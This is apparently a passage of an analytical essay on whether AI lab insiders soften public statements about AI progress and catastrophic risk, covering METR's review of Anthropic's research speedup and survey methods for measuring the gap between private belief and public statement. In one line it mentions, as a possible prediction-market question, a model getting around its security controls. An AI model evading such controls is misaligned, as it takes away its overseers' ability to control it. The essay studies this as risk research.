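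That counts against the second premise. If the leaders had been muting their forecasts, people who believed them would have expected too little progress, but those people would in fact have expected slightly too much. The leaders seem to have told the public roughly what they believed about the pace of AI progress, or exaggerated it a little. This doesn't show that they were equally frank about danger. A forecast of rapid progress helps a company raise money, whereas a high probability of catastrophe may not, and nobody can yet check how accurate such a probability is.

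The boldest forecasts also look better because progress was fast throughout the period. If AI had stalled in 2025, the superforecasters' caution would look wise, and executives would seem to have been promoting their products. Most forecasters, including Todd, rightly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. The median forecast was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, but fairly close on the other benchmarks.

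### What METR learned inside Anthropic

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed since the spring, but they changed their minds less than three months later. They work at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and follow AI about as closely as anyone outside a lab can.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) attributes this more to METR's assessment than to anything else. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the speedup. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive their model had produced,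 had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November.

All of them now expect that in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down, a company would rather have AI systems doing its research without humans than the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, who was the most bullish of the group, had previously given even odds of this happening before 2029.

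This is good evidence for the first premise, since a lab's unpublished data, even secondhand and heavily redacted, changed the minds of well-informed outsiders. But it wasn't the only thing that moved them. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already brought Kokotajlo's median date for AI that replaces a company's programmers forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, months before METR gained this access. METR may also be wrong. One of its main measures, a score combining many benchmarks, implied anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on assumptions about how difficult the tasks were.

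The assessment also made it possible to compare Anthropic's public and private statements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August the company publicly said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ..." In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that "we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two."

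The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Anthropic had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its assessment and did not see the unredacted version, thought the company had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

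"Not yet by a factor of 2" is a clear case of pooling, because it is true of a speedup of 1.1 and of 1.97. Unusually, outsiders know something about the private belief as well as the milder public statement, but they don't know why the two differed. Anthropic may have softened its statement to avoid alarming people. It may instead have wanted to keep a precise figure from its competitors, or its staff may have thought "less than 2" was a fair summary of an estimate they considered too high, and neither of these would be softening.

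### Muted signals, disbelief or poor methods

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that outsiders had no excuse for being surprised, because people inside the labs "were already shouting from the rooftops" that progress was speeding up. Six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times the old pace. Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher, had expected 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

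A good deal of evidence supports him. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues pointed out in *AI 2027* that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted human-level AI within five years. These predictions were public, but many people regarded them as hype. When Todd argued in March 2025 that such AI might well arrive by 2030, many readers accused him of believing the executives' sales talk. In terms of the worked example, these readers assumed that insiders would say "high" whatever the truth was, so they learned nothing when insiders said it. They corrected for more exaggeration than there was, which is the opposite of the error in the third premise.

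Outsiders sometimes understand a forecast and doubt it after careful thought. Anthropic had publicly forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an outside researcher gave the company some credit for making a prediction, tried to state it precisely enough to test, and explained why it seemed unlikely. The deadline hasn't passed, so the researcher may still be right.

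Other errors had nothing to do with what insiders said. Todd says he didn't know whether the faster AI progress since 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how benchmark scores grow. When a score doubles at a steady rate, rising from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as rising from 10 to 20, but he had treated it more like rising from 10 to 12. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and his forecasts improved. Lifland and colleagues are still trying to work out what was wrong with their model.

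More openness from the labs would have helped with the first of Todd's errors but not the second. Whether the faster trend was continuing depended partly on models the labs hadn't released, so outsiders needed evidence rather than franker opinions. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models in 2026 could still argue that, apart from a single jump, the pace hadn't changed. That argument no longer worked once the unreleased models were on the chart.

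Disbelief and poor methods, then, seem to explain more of the error in forecasts of AI progress than insiders' softened statements do. Softening could matter more in forecasts of danger, because insiders' claims about danger are harder to check and a softened one could mislead people for longer.

The fourth premise has the least evidence. The evidence is about what people expected, and nobody has shown that more precision from insiders would have changed a particular law or budget. The most likely harm is delay. Anthropic published "not yet by a factor of 2" in August, and the public didn't learn how close to 2 the private estimate was until November 5. If the company was moving at twice its old pace, it made about as much progress in those months as it once made in half a year.

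## How to measure the gap and the flow

To learn whether AI insiders as a group soften what they say, researchers would have to compare what those insiders privately believe with what outsiders hear. The gap is the difference between the two, and the flow is how much of what insiders believe reaches outsiders and how long it takes. Both are hard to measure because an employee who is afraid to tell a journalist that she expects a catastrophe may be just as afraid to tell a pollster.

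### Surveys that protect the people who answer

One way to measure the gap is to assign people at random to answer either anonymously or by name. Suppose 400 lab researchers take part. In the anonymous half, 45 percent put the chance of catastrophe above 10 percent. In the half who know their names will appear beside their answers, 25 percent do. Because assignment was random, the two groups should hold similar beliefs, so the 20-point difference is the effect of being named, give or take about 9 points. Braghieri ran this kind of experiment with students.

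Some frightened employees will drop out when they learn they are in the named group, leaving those who are calm or brave. The researchers could instead ask everyone to accept either version before assigning them, but then the most frightened people would never enter the study. Either way, the study will probably underestimate the gap.

Randomized response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, hides each person's belief even from the researchers. In one version, every employee secretly rolls a die before answering "Do you put the chance of catastrophe above 10 percent?" Anyone who rolls a six must say yes, anyone who rolls a one must say no, and everyone else tells the truth. About one-sixth of employees therefore have to say yes, and about two-thirds answer honestly. If 40 percent say yes, the true share is about (0.40 − 1/6) ÷ (2/3), or 35 percent.

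The protection is only partial. If 35 percent of the staff hold the belief, someone who says yes is about 73 percent likely to hold it, and a suspicious employer might consider that enough evidence. The die also adds noise. With 200 people, the estimate of 35 percent is accurate to within about 10 percentage points, compared with 7 for a direct question that everyone answered honestly.

Randomized response also depends on people following the rules. An employee who rolls a six but isn't worried may not want to give the required yes, because it looks like a confession. In 2018 Leslie John and colleagues found that this reluctance could make the method produce lower estimates than direct questions, and sometimes impossible negative ones. The method did better in Mississippi, where Bryn Rosenfeld, Kosuke Imai and Jacob Shapiro checked it against the official result of a 2011 referendum on abortion.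 People asked directly underreported voting against the measure, and randomized response came much closer to the actual count.

In a list experiment, half of the staff see three harmless statements, such as "I have worked at more than one AI company," and report how many are true of them but not which. The other half see the same three and a sensitive one, such as "I think AI is more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe." If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.2, about 30 percent of the staff hold the sensitive belief.

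This method is very imprecise for small groups. Suppose each list went to 200 people and their answers had a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of the difference would be the square root of (1/200 + 1/200), or 0.1, which gives a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. If the estimate were 30 percent, the true share could be anywhere from 10 to 50 percent. A lab with 50 safety researchers could put only 25 in each group, and the margin would be about 55 points. A margin of 5 points would require more than 6,000 people, over five times as many as signed the July letter on pacing AI research. Even if every employee took part, the error would remain because each of them would still see only one list.

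For most questions about AI insiders, a plain anonymous survey run by someone the staff trust is probably better than a list experiment. The list experiment adds noise, which is worth accepting only if the survey would misstate the true share by a lot. If employees distrust even an outside pollster, randomized response is a reasonable compromise.

### Asking insiders what their colleagues believe

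A second-order question asks people what they think others believe. In a 2022 "metasurvey," Julian Michael and colleagues gave researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with language, a series of statements. For each one, the researchers said whether they agreed and guessed what share of the field did. On average, they guessed that 47 percent would agree that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17 percent did.

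A few loud enthusiasts could produce that mistake without anyone hiding a view. Or the guesses may have been about right and the sample unrepresentative, since only about 5 percent of the researchers Michael's team wanted to reach took part.

Second-order questions, which ask people to guess their colleagues' views, would help to explain a gap at a lab. Suppose 40 percent of the staff privately put the chance of catastrophe above 10 percent. If staff guess, on average, that only 10 percent of their colleagues hold this view, they are underestimating how common it is (pluralistic ignorance), and publishing the result might be enough to get them talking. If they guess 40 percent, they already know how common the view is and are quiet for some other reason, like most of the silent employees whom Milliken and colleagues interviewed.

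Answers to second-order questions are easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts what share of them would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23 percent, which the institute at first presented as the probability of that scenario. The institute corrected the wording after a critic objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025).

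Drazen Prelec of MIT found a way to use people's predictions of each other's answers to reward honesty about beliefs that nobody can check. His "Bayesian truth serum" (2004) gives a higher score to answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. Each person's score is the logarithm of the ratio of their answer's actual share to its predicted share, plus a bonus for predicting others' answers well. Suppose everyone predicts that 15 percent of the staff will answer "above 10 percent," and 30 percent do. Before the bonus, those who gave that answer score log(30/15), or 0.69 points, and those who answered "10 percent or below" score log(70/85), or −0.19.

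This rewards honesty because people can infer something about others' beliefs from their own. Whatever led Ruth to 20 percent may have worried some of her colleagues too, so she should expect worry to be more common than the group predicts. She should therefore expect the highest reward for answering honestly. Prelec proved that this works in a large group if everyone else is honest and people draw the right conclusions from their own views. But an employee who is sure that she is the only one worried may not reason this way.

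No payment from a pollster would make up for losing a job, so the method is useful only when people already feel fairly safe. In 2012 John, Loewenstein and Prelec tried it in an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists about bad research practices. They told some of them that the size of a donation to charity would depend on how truthful their answers were. Of those told this, 1.7 percent admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6 percent of the others. The incentive had more effect on admissions of practices that people found harder to defend. Donating to charity also avoids having to pay an anonymous person.

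### Why surveys of AI researchers seem to disagree

Newspapers have reported both that AI researchers fear extinction and that hardly any of them do. The first claim comes mostly from an October 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that 38 to 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The second claim comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?*, a 2026 paper by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL), which analyzed answers 4,260 researchers gave in the summer of 2024. Only about 3 percent named existential risk as their biggest worry.

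| Survey | Who answered | What they were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLP metasurvey, 2022 | 327 researchers | Could AI decisions plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war? | 36% agreed |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 1,321 of the 2,778 | How likely is AI to cause human extinction or similar disempowerment? | 47% said at least 10% |
| UCL, 2024 | 3,718 of the 4,260 | What one thing most worries you about AI? | 3.4% named existential risk |
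| *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 2025 | About 110 experts | Should technical AI researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 78% agreed |

A single researcher could be counted in all four results without contradicting herself. Suppose she puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent but is sure that fake videos are already corrupting elections. She would agree with the 36 percent and the 78 percent, be among AI Impacts' 47 percent, and tell UCL that she worried most about misinformation. If every researcher thought as she does, UCL would have found nobody who named existential risk.

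The UCL figure also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Karanam explains in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that she did most of the coding by hand and that it involved subjective judgment. "Alignment and control" was a separate category with 4 percent of answers, and "disempowerment" had 1 percent. Adding both would bring the total to at most 8.4 percent, and perhaps less, because one answer could go into several categories. That is still a small minority, so it still seems right that most researchers worry more about how people will use AI.

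AI Impacts has found large effects of wording in its own surveys. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. The date was 2116 when they asked about every occupation, although an occupation is presumably a bundle of tasks. People asked for the year by which machines had an even chance of doing every task gave dates about 17 years away, while the answers of those asked for probabilities in fixed years implied 34 years.

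The most extreme example comes from a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked members of the public about the risk of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5 percent when people gave percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they gave odds after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. The respondents were college graduates, and AI experts may be less suggestible. But if a lab asks its staff for percentages one year and odds the next, the new wording could easily change the answers more than any softening does.

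Nonresponse could matter as much. About 15 percent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 percent for their own survey, counting everyone who started it. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods gives 4 percent for that survey, which is right if one counts only the answers UCL analyzed. In the AI Impacts survey, 47 percent of respondents gave extinction at least a 10 percent chance. The share among everyone invited could be as low as 7 percent if none of the people who didn't reply would have agreed, or as high as 92 percent if all of them would have. Neither extreme seems likely, but ruling them out requires assumptions about the people who didn't reply.

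In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading AI society, said he read AI Impacts' survey questions and declined to take part because many of them assumed the perspective of "AI-doomers." If other skeptics did the same, the results are too gloomy. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, who also didn't take part, suspected that such surveys attract junior people with less email to answer. But Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the answers about extremely bad outcomes. They also paid participants and revealed little about the subject in the invitation, and only about 10 percent of those who took part had thought a great deal about AI's effects on society. Campaigners therefore probably didn't dominate the sample, though people who had thought more about the risks gave higher probabilities.

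UCL didn't pay participants. It invited people who had posted papers in four AI-related categories, including scientists from other fields who only use AI as a tool and may have less reason to think about superintelligence. About three-quarters of participants worked at universities or research organizations, and "industry" included any company, so the survey can't show what frontier-lab staff think. However, Karanam reports that about the same proportion of participants in industry and academia named existential risk.

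None of these surveys measured softening. Respondents answered only once, most of them were outsiders, and no survey compared their answers with what they said in public.

### Polls of people who work on AI

Gladstone AI, a consulting firm, came closer in a report for the US State Department by asking technical staff at frontier labs for their private estimates of the chance that an AI incident would have global and irreversible effects during 2024. The answers ranged from 4 to 20 percent, though Gladstone warned that they were informal and probably biased. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) quotes a co-author of the report as saying that the level of concern among lab workers was "difficult to overstate."

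These are private beliefs with a probability, an event and a deadline, which is more than most polls provide. But a range gives only the lowest and highest answers, so it doesn't show what a typical employee thought. The year passed without such an incident, but that doesn't refute any of the estimates. If the same people had answered every year since, we would know by now whether their estimates were generally too high.

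In October 2026 Movchan Agency, a marketing firm, published a poll of AI workers. According to Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, 82 percent said they had kept a concern to themselves in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54 percent had done so more than once. Asked why, 42 percent mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40 percent fear of losing equity.

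The 82 percent is less alarming than it sounds. Of the MBA students whom Milliken and colleagues interviewed, 85 percent had also kept quiet at least once, though few of them worked on anything dangerous. The agency's question covered worries about safety, capability or accuracy, so it would count an engineer who once failed to mention a chatbot's arithmetic errors. It also asked about meetings inside the company, so it doesn't measure what the public was missing. The reasons for keeping quiet are more interesting, because the students barely mentioned fear of losing equity. But a marketing firm benefits from a striking number, and readers would need to know how it found its respondents and what it counted as an AI worker before relying on this one.

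The following month, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, only 35 percent preferred slower progress. Opinion may well have shifted by the 15 or more points between these results, given the events of 2026, but the surveys asked different questions. AI Impacts asked what pace would make people most optimistic about humanity's future, not whether they favored a slowdown. "Slowing or stopping" also combines people who want a modest delay with people who want a ban. To show a change of opinion, someone would have to put the 2023 question to a similar sample again.

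### Comparing private and public documents

When insiders are no longer alive to survey, historians can still compare what an organization wrote for itself with what it told the public. In 2017, Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes did this for the oil company ExxonMobil, classifying 187 documents from 1977 to 2014 by their position on whether climate change was real and caused by people. About 80 percent of the internal documents and 83 percent of the company's peer-reviewed papers acknowledged that it was. Of its editorial-style advertisements in The New York Times, only 12 percent did so, while 81 percent expressed doubt.

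In 2023 Supran, Oreskes and Stefan Rahmstorf measured the private side of the comparison by checking the global warming projections that Exxon's scientists had made or reported between 1977 and 2003. They found that 63 to 83 percent were accurate. An internal memo from 1988, which recommended that Exxon emphasize the uncertainty of the science, is evidence of why the public message was different. The Exxon case therefore has what a critic needs to establish softening, which is a record of the private assessment, a milder public statement and a reason for the difference.

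ExxonMobil objected that the researchers had chosen documents selectively. It also pointed out that its scientists had published their findings openly, but few newspaper readers see atmospheric science journals, and the company told that larger audience something else. Another objection was that Exxon and Mobil were separate companies until 1999, and that many of the early advertisements were Mobil's. Supran and Oreskes responded in 2020 by analyzing the companies separately, and found that each had misled the public. Anyone studying an AI lab faces a similar problem, because the person who writes a worried memo is seldom the person who writes the press release. Comparing the two can show that a company's message was milder than its own experts' assessment, but not that any individual softened a belief.

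A similar study of a lab would pair internal and public statements made on the same subject in the same month. The researchers would remove names and any mention of the audience, then have several people independently judge how likely each statement makes a danger sound. The hard part would be getting a fair sample of the internal documents, because companies rarely hand them over unless a court makes them.

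Courts have done so for OpenAI. Elon Musk, one of its founders, sued it in 2024 for abandoning its original mission, and OpenAI replied by publishing some of the founders' old emails. In January 2016 its research director, Ilya Sutskever, had written to Musk and others that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building advanced AI. He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered "Yup." A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had publicly said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish. The emails show both a reservation the public hadn't heard and a motive for not mentioning it. But they concern openness rather than danger, so they don't show that the founders played down a risk.

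Later disclosures in the case included notes that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had written to himself. Private notes are unusually good evidence of belief because the writer has no audience to please. But lawyers on both sides pick the passages that help them, and the rest often stays sealed. The documents also cover whatever the lawsuit is about, so a dispute over a company's legal structure may reveal nothing about how likely its staff think a catastrophe is. Lawsuits can also make such notes rarer, since employees who have seen a court publish a colleague's diary may stop keeping their own.

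### People who leave, and people who bet

Another way to look for softening is to compare what people said in public while they worked at a lab with what they said after they left. Suppose judges rate the alarm in each statement from 0 to 10, and the average rises from 3 to 7 for people who leave and from 3 to 5 over the same months for colleagues who stay. News that affected everyone probably explains 2 points of the leavers' 4-point rise. The other 2 could mean that they had softened their statements while employed, but they could also reflect a change of mind, because becoming more worried is a reason to resign.

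OpenAI's exit agreements offer a cleaner test. The people OpenAI released from them in May 2024 had already left, so resigning can't explain a change in what they said afterward. If they became blunter in June while former employees of other labs did not, the agreement was probably part of the reason. Researchers would also have to rule out the scandal that led to the release as the cause, perhaps by checking whether former OpenAI staff who never signed also became blunter.

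Jacob Coxon's claim that senior people sound calmer in the press than in private is also testable in principle. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Zeteo. Comparing a dated note of what one executive told him with an interview the same executive gave that month would provide better evidence than many general descriptions.

Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied prediction markets in which employees of Google, Ford and a third, unnamed firm bet on their company's future. The market forecasts had up to 25 percent lower squared error than those of the firms' own experts, though Google's prices leaned toward outcomes good for the company. A market lets an employee bet against a launch date without voicing doubt in a meeting, and the price on a given date can be compared with the company's announcement.

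Markets can't measure a belief like Ruth's directly. A contract that pays if AI kills most people is worth almost nothing to its owner, who would probably be dead by the time it paid. Few people want to tie up money until 2045, either. Employees could instead bet on nearer events, such as whether a model will get around its security controls by June. They would need pseudonyms that their managers can't link to them, and the company would have to exclude anyone who could make the event happen.

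### Four things to measure

The gap is the difference between what an insider believes and what listeners take her to mean. To measure it, researchers have to turn words into numbers. Suppose a group of legislative aides listens to Ruth's podcast and, on average, takes "serious risks" to mean 8 percent. She believes the figure is 20 percent, so her gap is 12 points. A study should report the typical size of individual gaps as well as their average. If half of the staff understate by 10 points and half exaggerate by 10, the average gap is zero, even though each person's listeners are off by 10 points.

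Delay is the time between insiders coming to believe something and outsiders hearing it. For Anthropic's private estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research, the delay was somewhere between two and just over three months. For a broader measure, researchers could compare the date when half of a lab's staff first accept a claim in an anonymous survey with the date when the company first states it publicly.

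Researchers have to measure loss separately for each route, such as safety reports, briefings and the press. They could follow a set of specific concerns from the day employees raise them. Suppose that of 40 concerns, 24 reach the board, 12 appear in the confidential summary that goes to the state, and three appear in the published report. The losses at each step are 40, 50 and 75 percent. Some loss is healthy, since a few concerns will be mistaken and others will contain details that would help attackers. Someone who knows the subject would have to judge which ones should have gone further. For private briefings, researchers could ask the insider beforehand what she most wants to get across, and ask the official the next day what he heard.

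Correction is the share of the gap that listeners close themselves. To measure it, researchers can ask the aides what they think Ruth's phrase means, and then what they think she really believes. If the average answers are 8 and 11 percent, the aides have closed 3 points of the 12-point gap, or 25 percent. A negative figure would mean that they think she is exaggerating, as a salesperson might, and discount what she says. This measure matters most for policy, because even a small gap can mislead listeners who adjust in the wrong direction.

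### A study that someone could run

A university team could measure much of this by surveying about 600 researchers from three labs. It would ask each of them for the probability, as a percentage, of a catastrophe as Ruth defined it by a set date. 300 would answer anonymously and 300 by name, which would let the team measure the difference in the share who say "above 10 percent" to within about 8 percentage points. Everyone would also guess their colleagues' answers. The team could also ask whether people agree with *Pacing the Frontier* and whether they would have signed a letter that asked for a slowdown now. The answers would help separate people who want a slowdown now from those who agree only with the letter's more careful wording.

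The survey should include several questions whose answers will be known within a year, such as whether a lab will report a serious incident to California. Comparing the forecasts with the outcomes would show whether the people who think catastrophe is most likely are also good at judging smaller dangers. The team should repeat the survey every six months to distinguish people who were worried all along from people who became worried. A separate group of aides, officials and journalists would then interpret the public statements.

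Anonymity is hard to guarantee in a small group. Suppose ten people on a safety team give answers that average 20 percent in January. One resigns, the other nine answer as before, and the average in July is 12 percent. Their manager can work out that the person who left had answered 92 percent, because the ten answers added up to 200 and the remaining nine add up to 108. The survey team would have to combine small groups, publish ranges instead of exact averages, and never report results for a single office.

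A court could also demand the data. Boston College promised confidentiality to former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland who recorded their memories for an archive. In 2011 the US government subpoenaed some of the recordings on behalf of British police, and courts ordered the college to hand over some of them. A survey team shouldn't promise more confidentiality than the law allows. It would do better not to collect names in the anonymous group, and to destroy anything that could link an answer to a person.

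Employees might break a contract by answering a survey, because an estimate that rests on an unreleased model could reveal something about it. The whistleblower laws wouldn't help much, because they don't protect what an employee tells a professor running a survey. The labs could solve this by promising in writing not to punish participants or try to identify them. They may hesitate, particularly when they are selling shares. If a survey found that half of a company's researchers expect a catastrophe, the company's lawyers would have to consider whether it needed to tell investors.

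The named group raises an ethical problem. Being named has the strongest effect when people believe their employer will read their answers, but then some may suffer for being honest. Pretending that the answers will be public would be safer for them, but it would deceive them about who will see their answers, which is what they most need to trust. A milder version would tell them truthfully that a few colleagues will see what they wrote, but it would probably find a smaller gap than a real interview would.

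The team also has to decide what to do if someone anonymously writes that a model is out of control. The team can't ask that person follow-up questions, and it may be wrong to wait until the results are published. Before participants start, the team should therefore tell them how to report an urgent danger and that they shouldn't use the survey to do it.

Labs with the most to hide may refuse to take part, and a lab that agrees might want to publish only a flattering result. The team should insist on the right to publish whatever it finds, and register its questions and analysis in advance. If every lab refuses, the team can still measure how listeners correct for what they hear, which requires only public statements and willing listeners. It can also invite insiders directly, as Field and colleagues did for their interviews.
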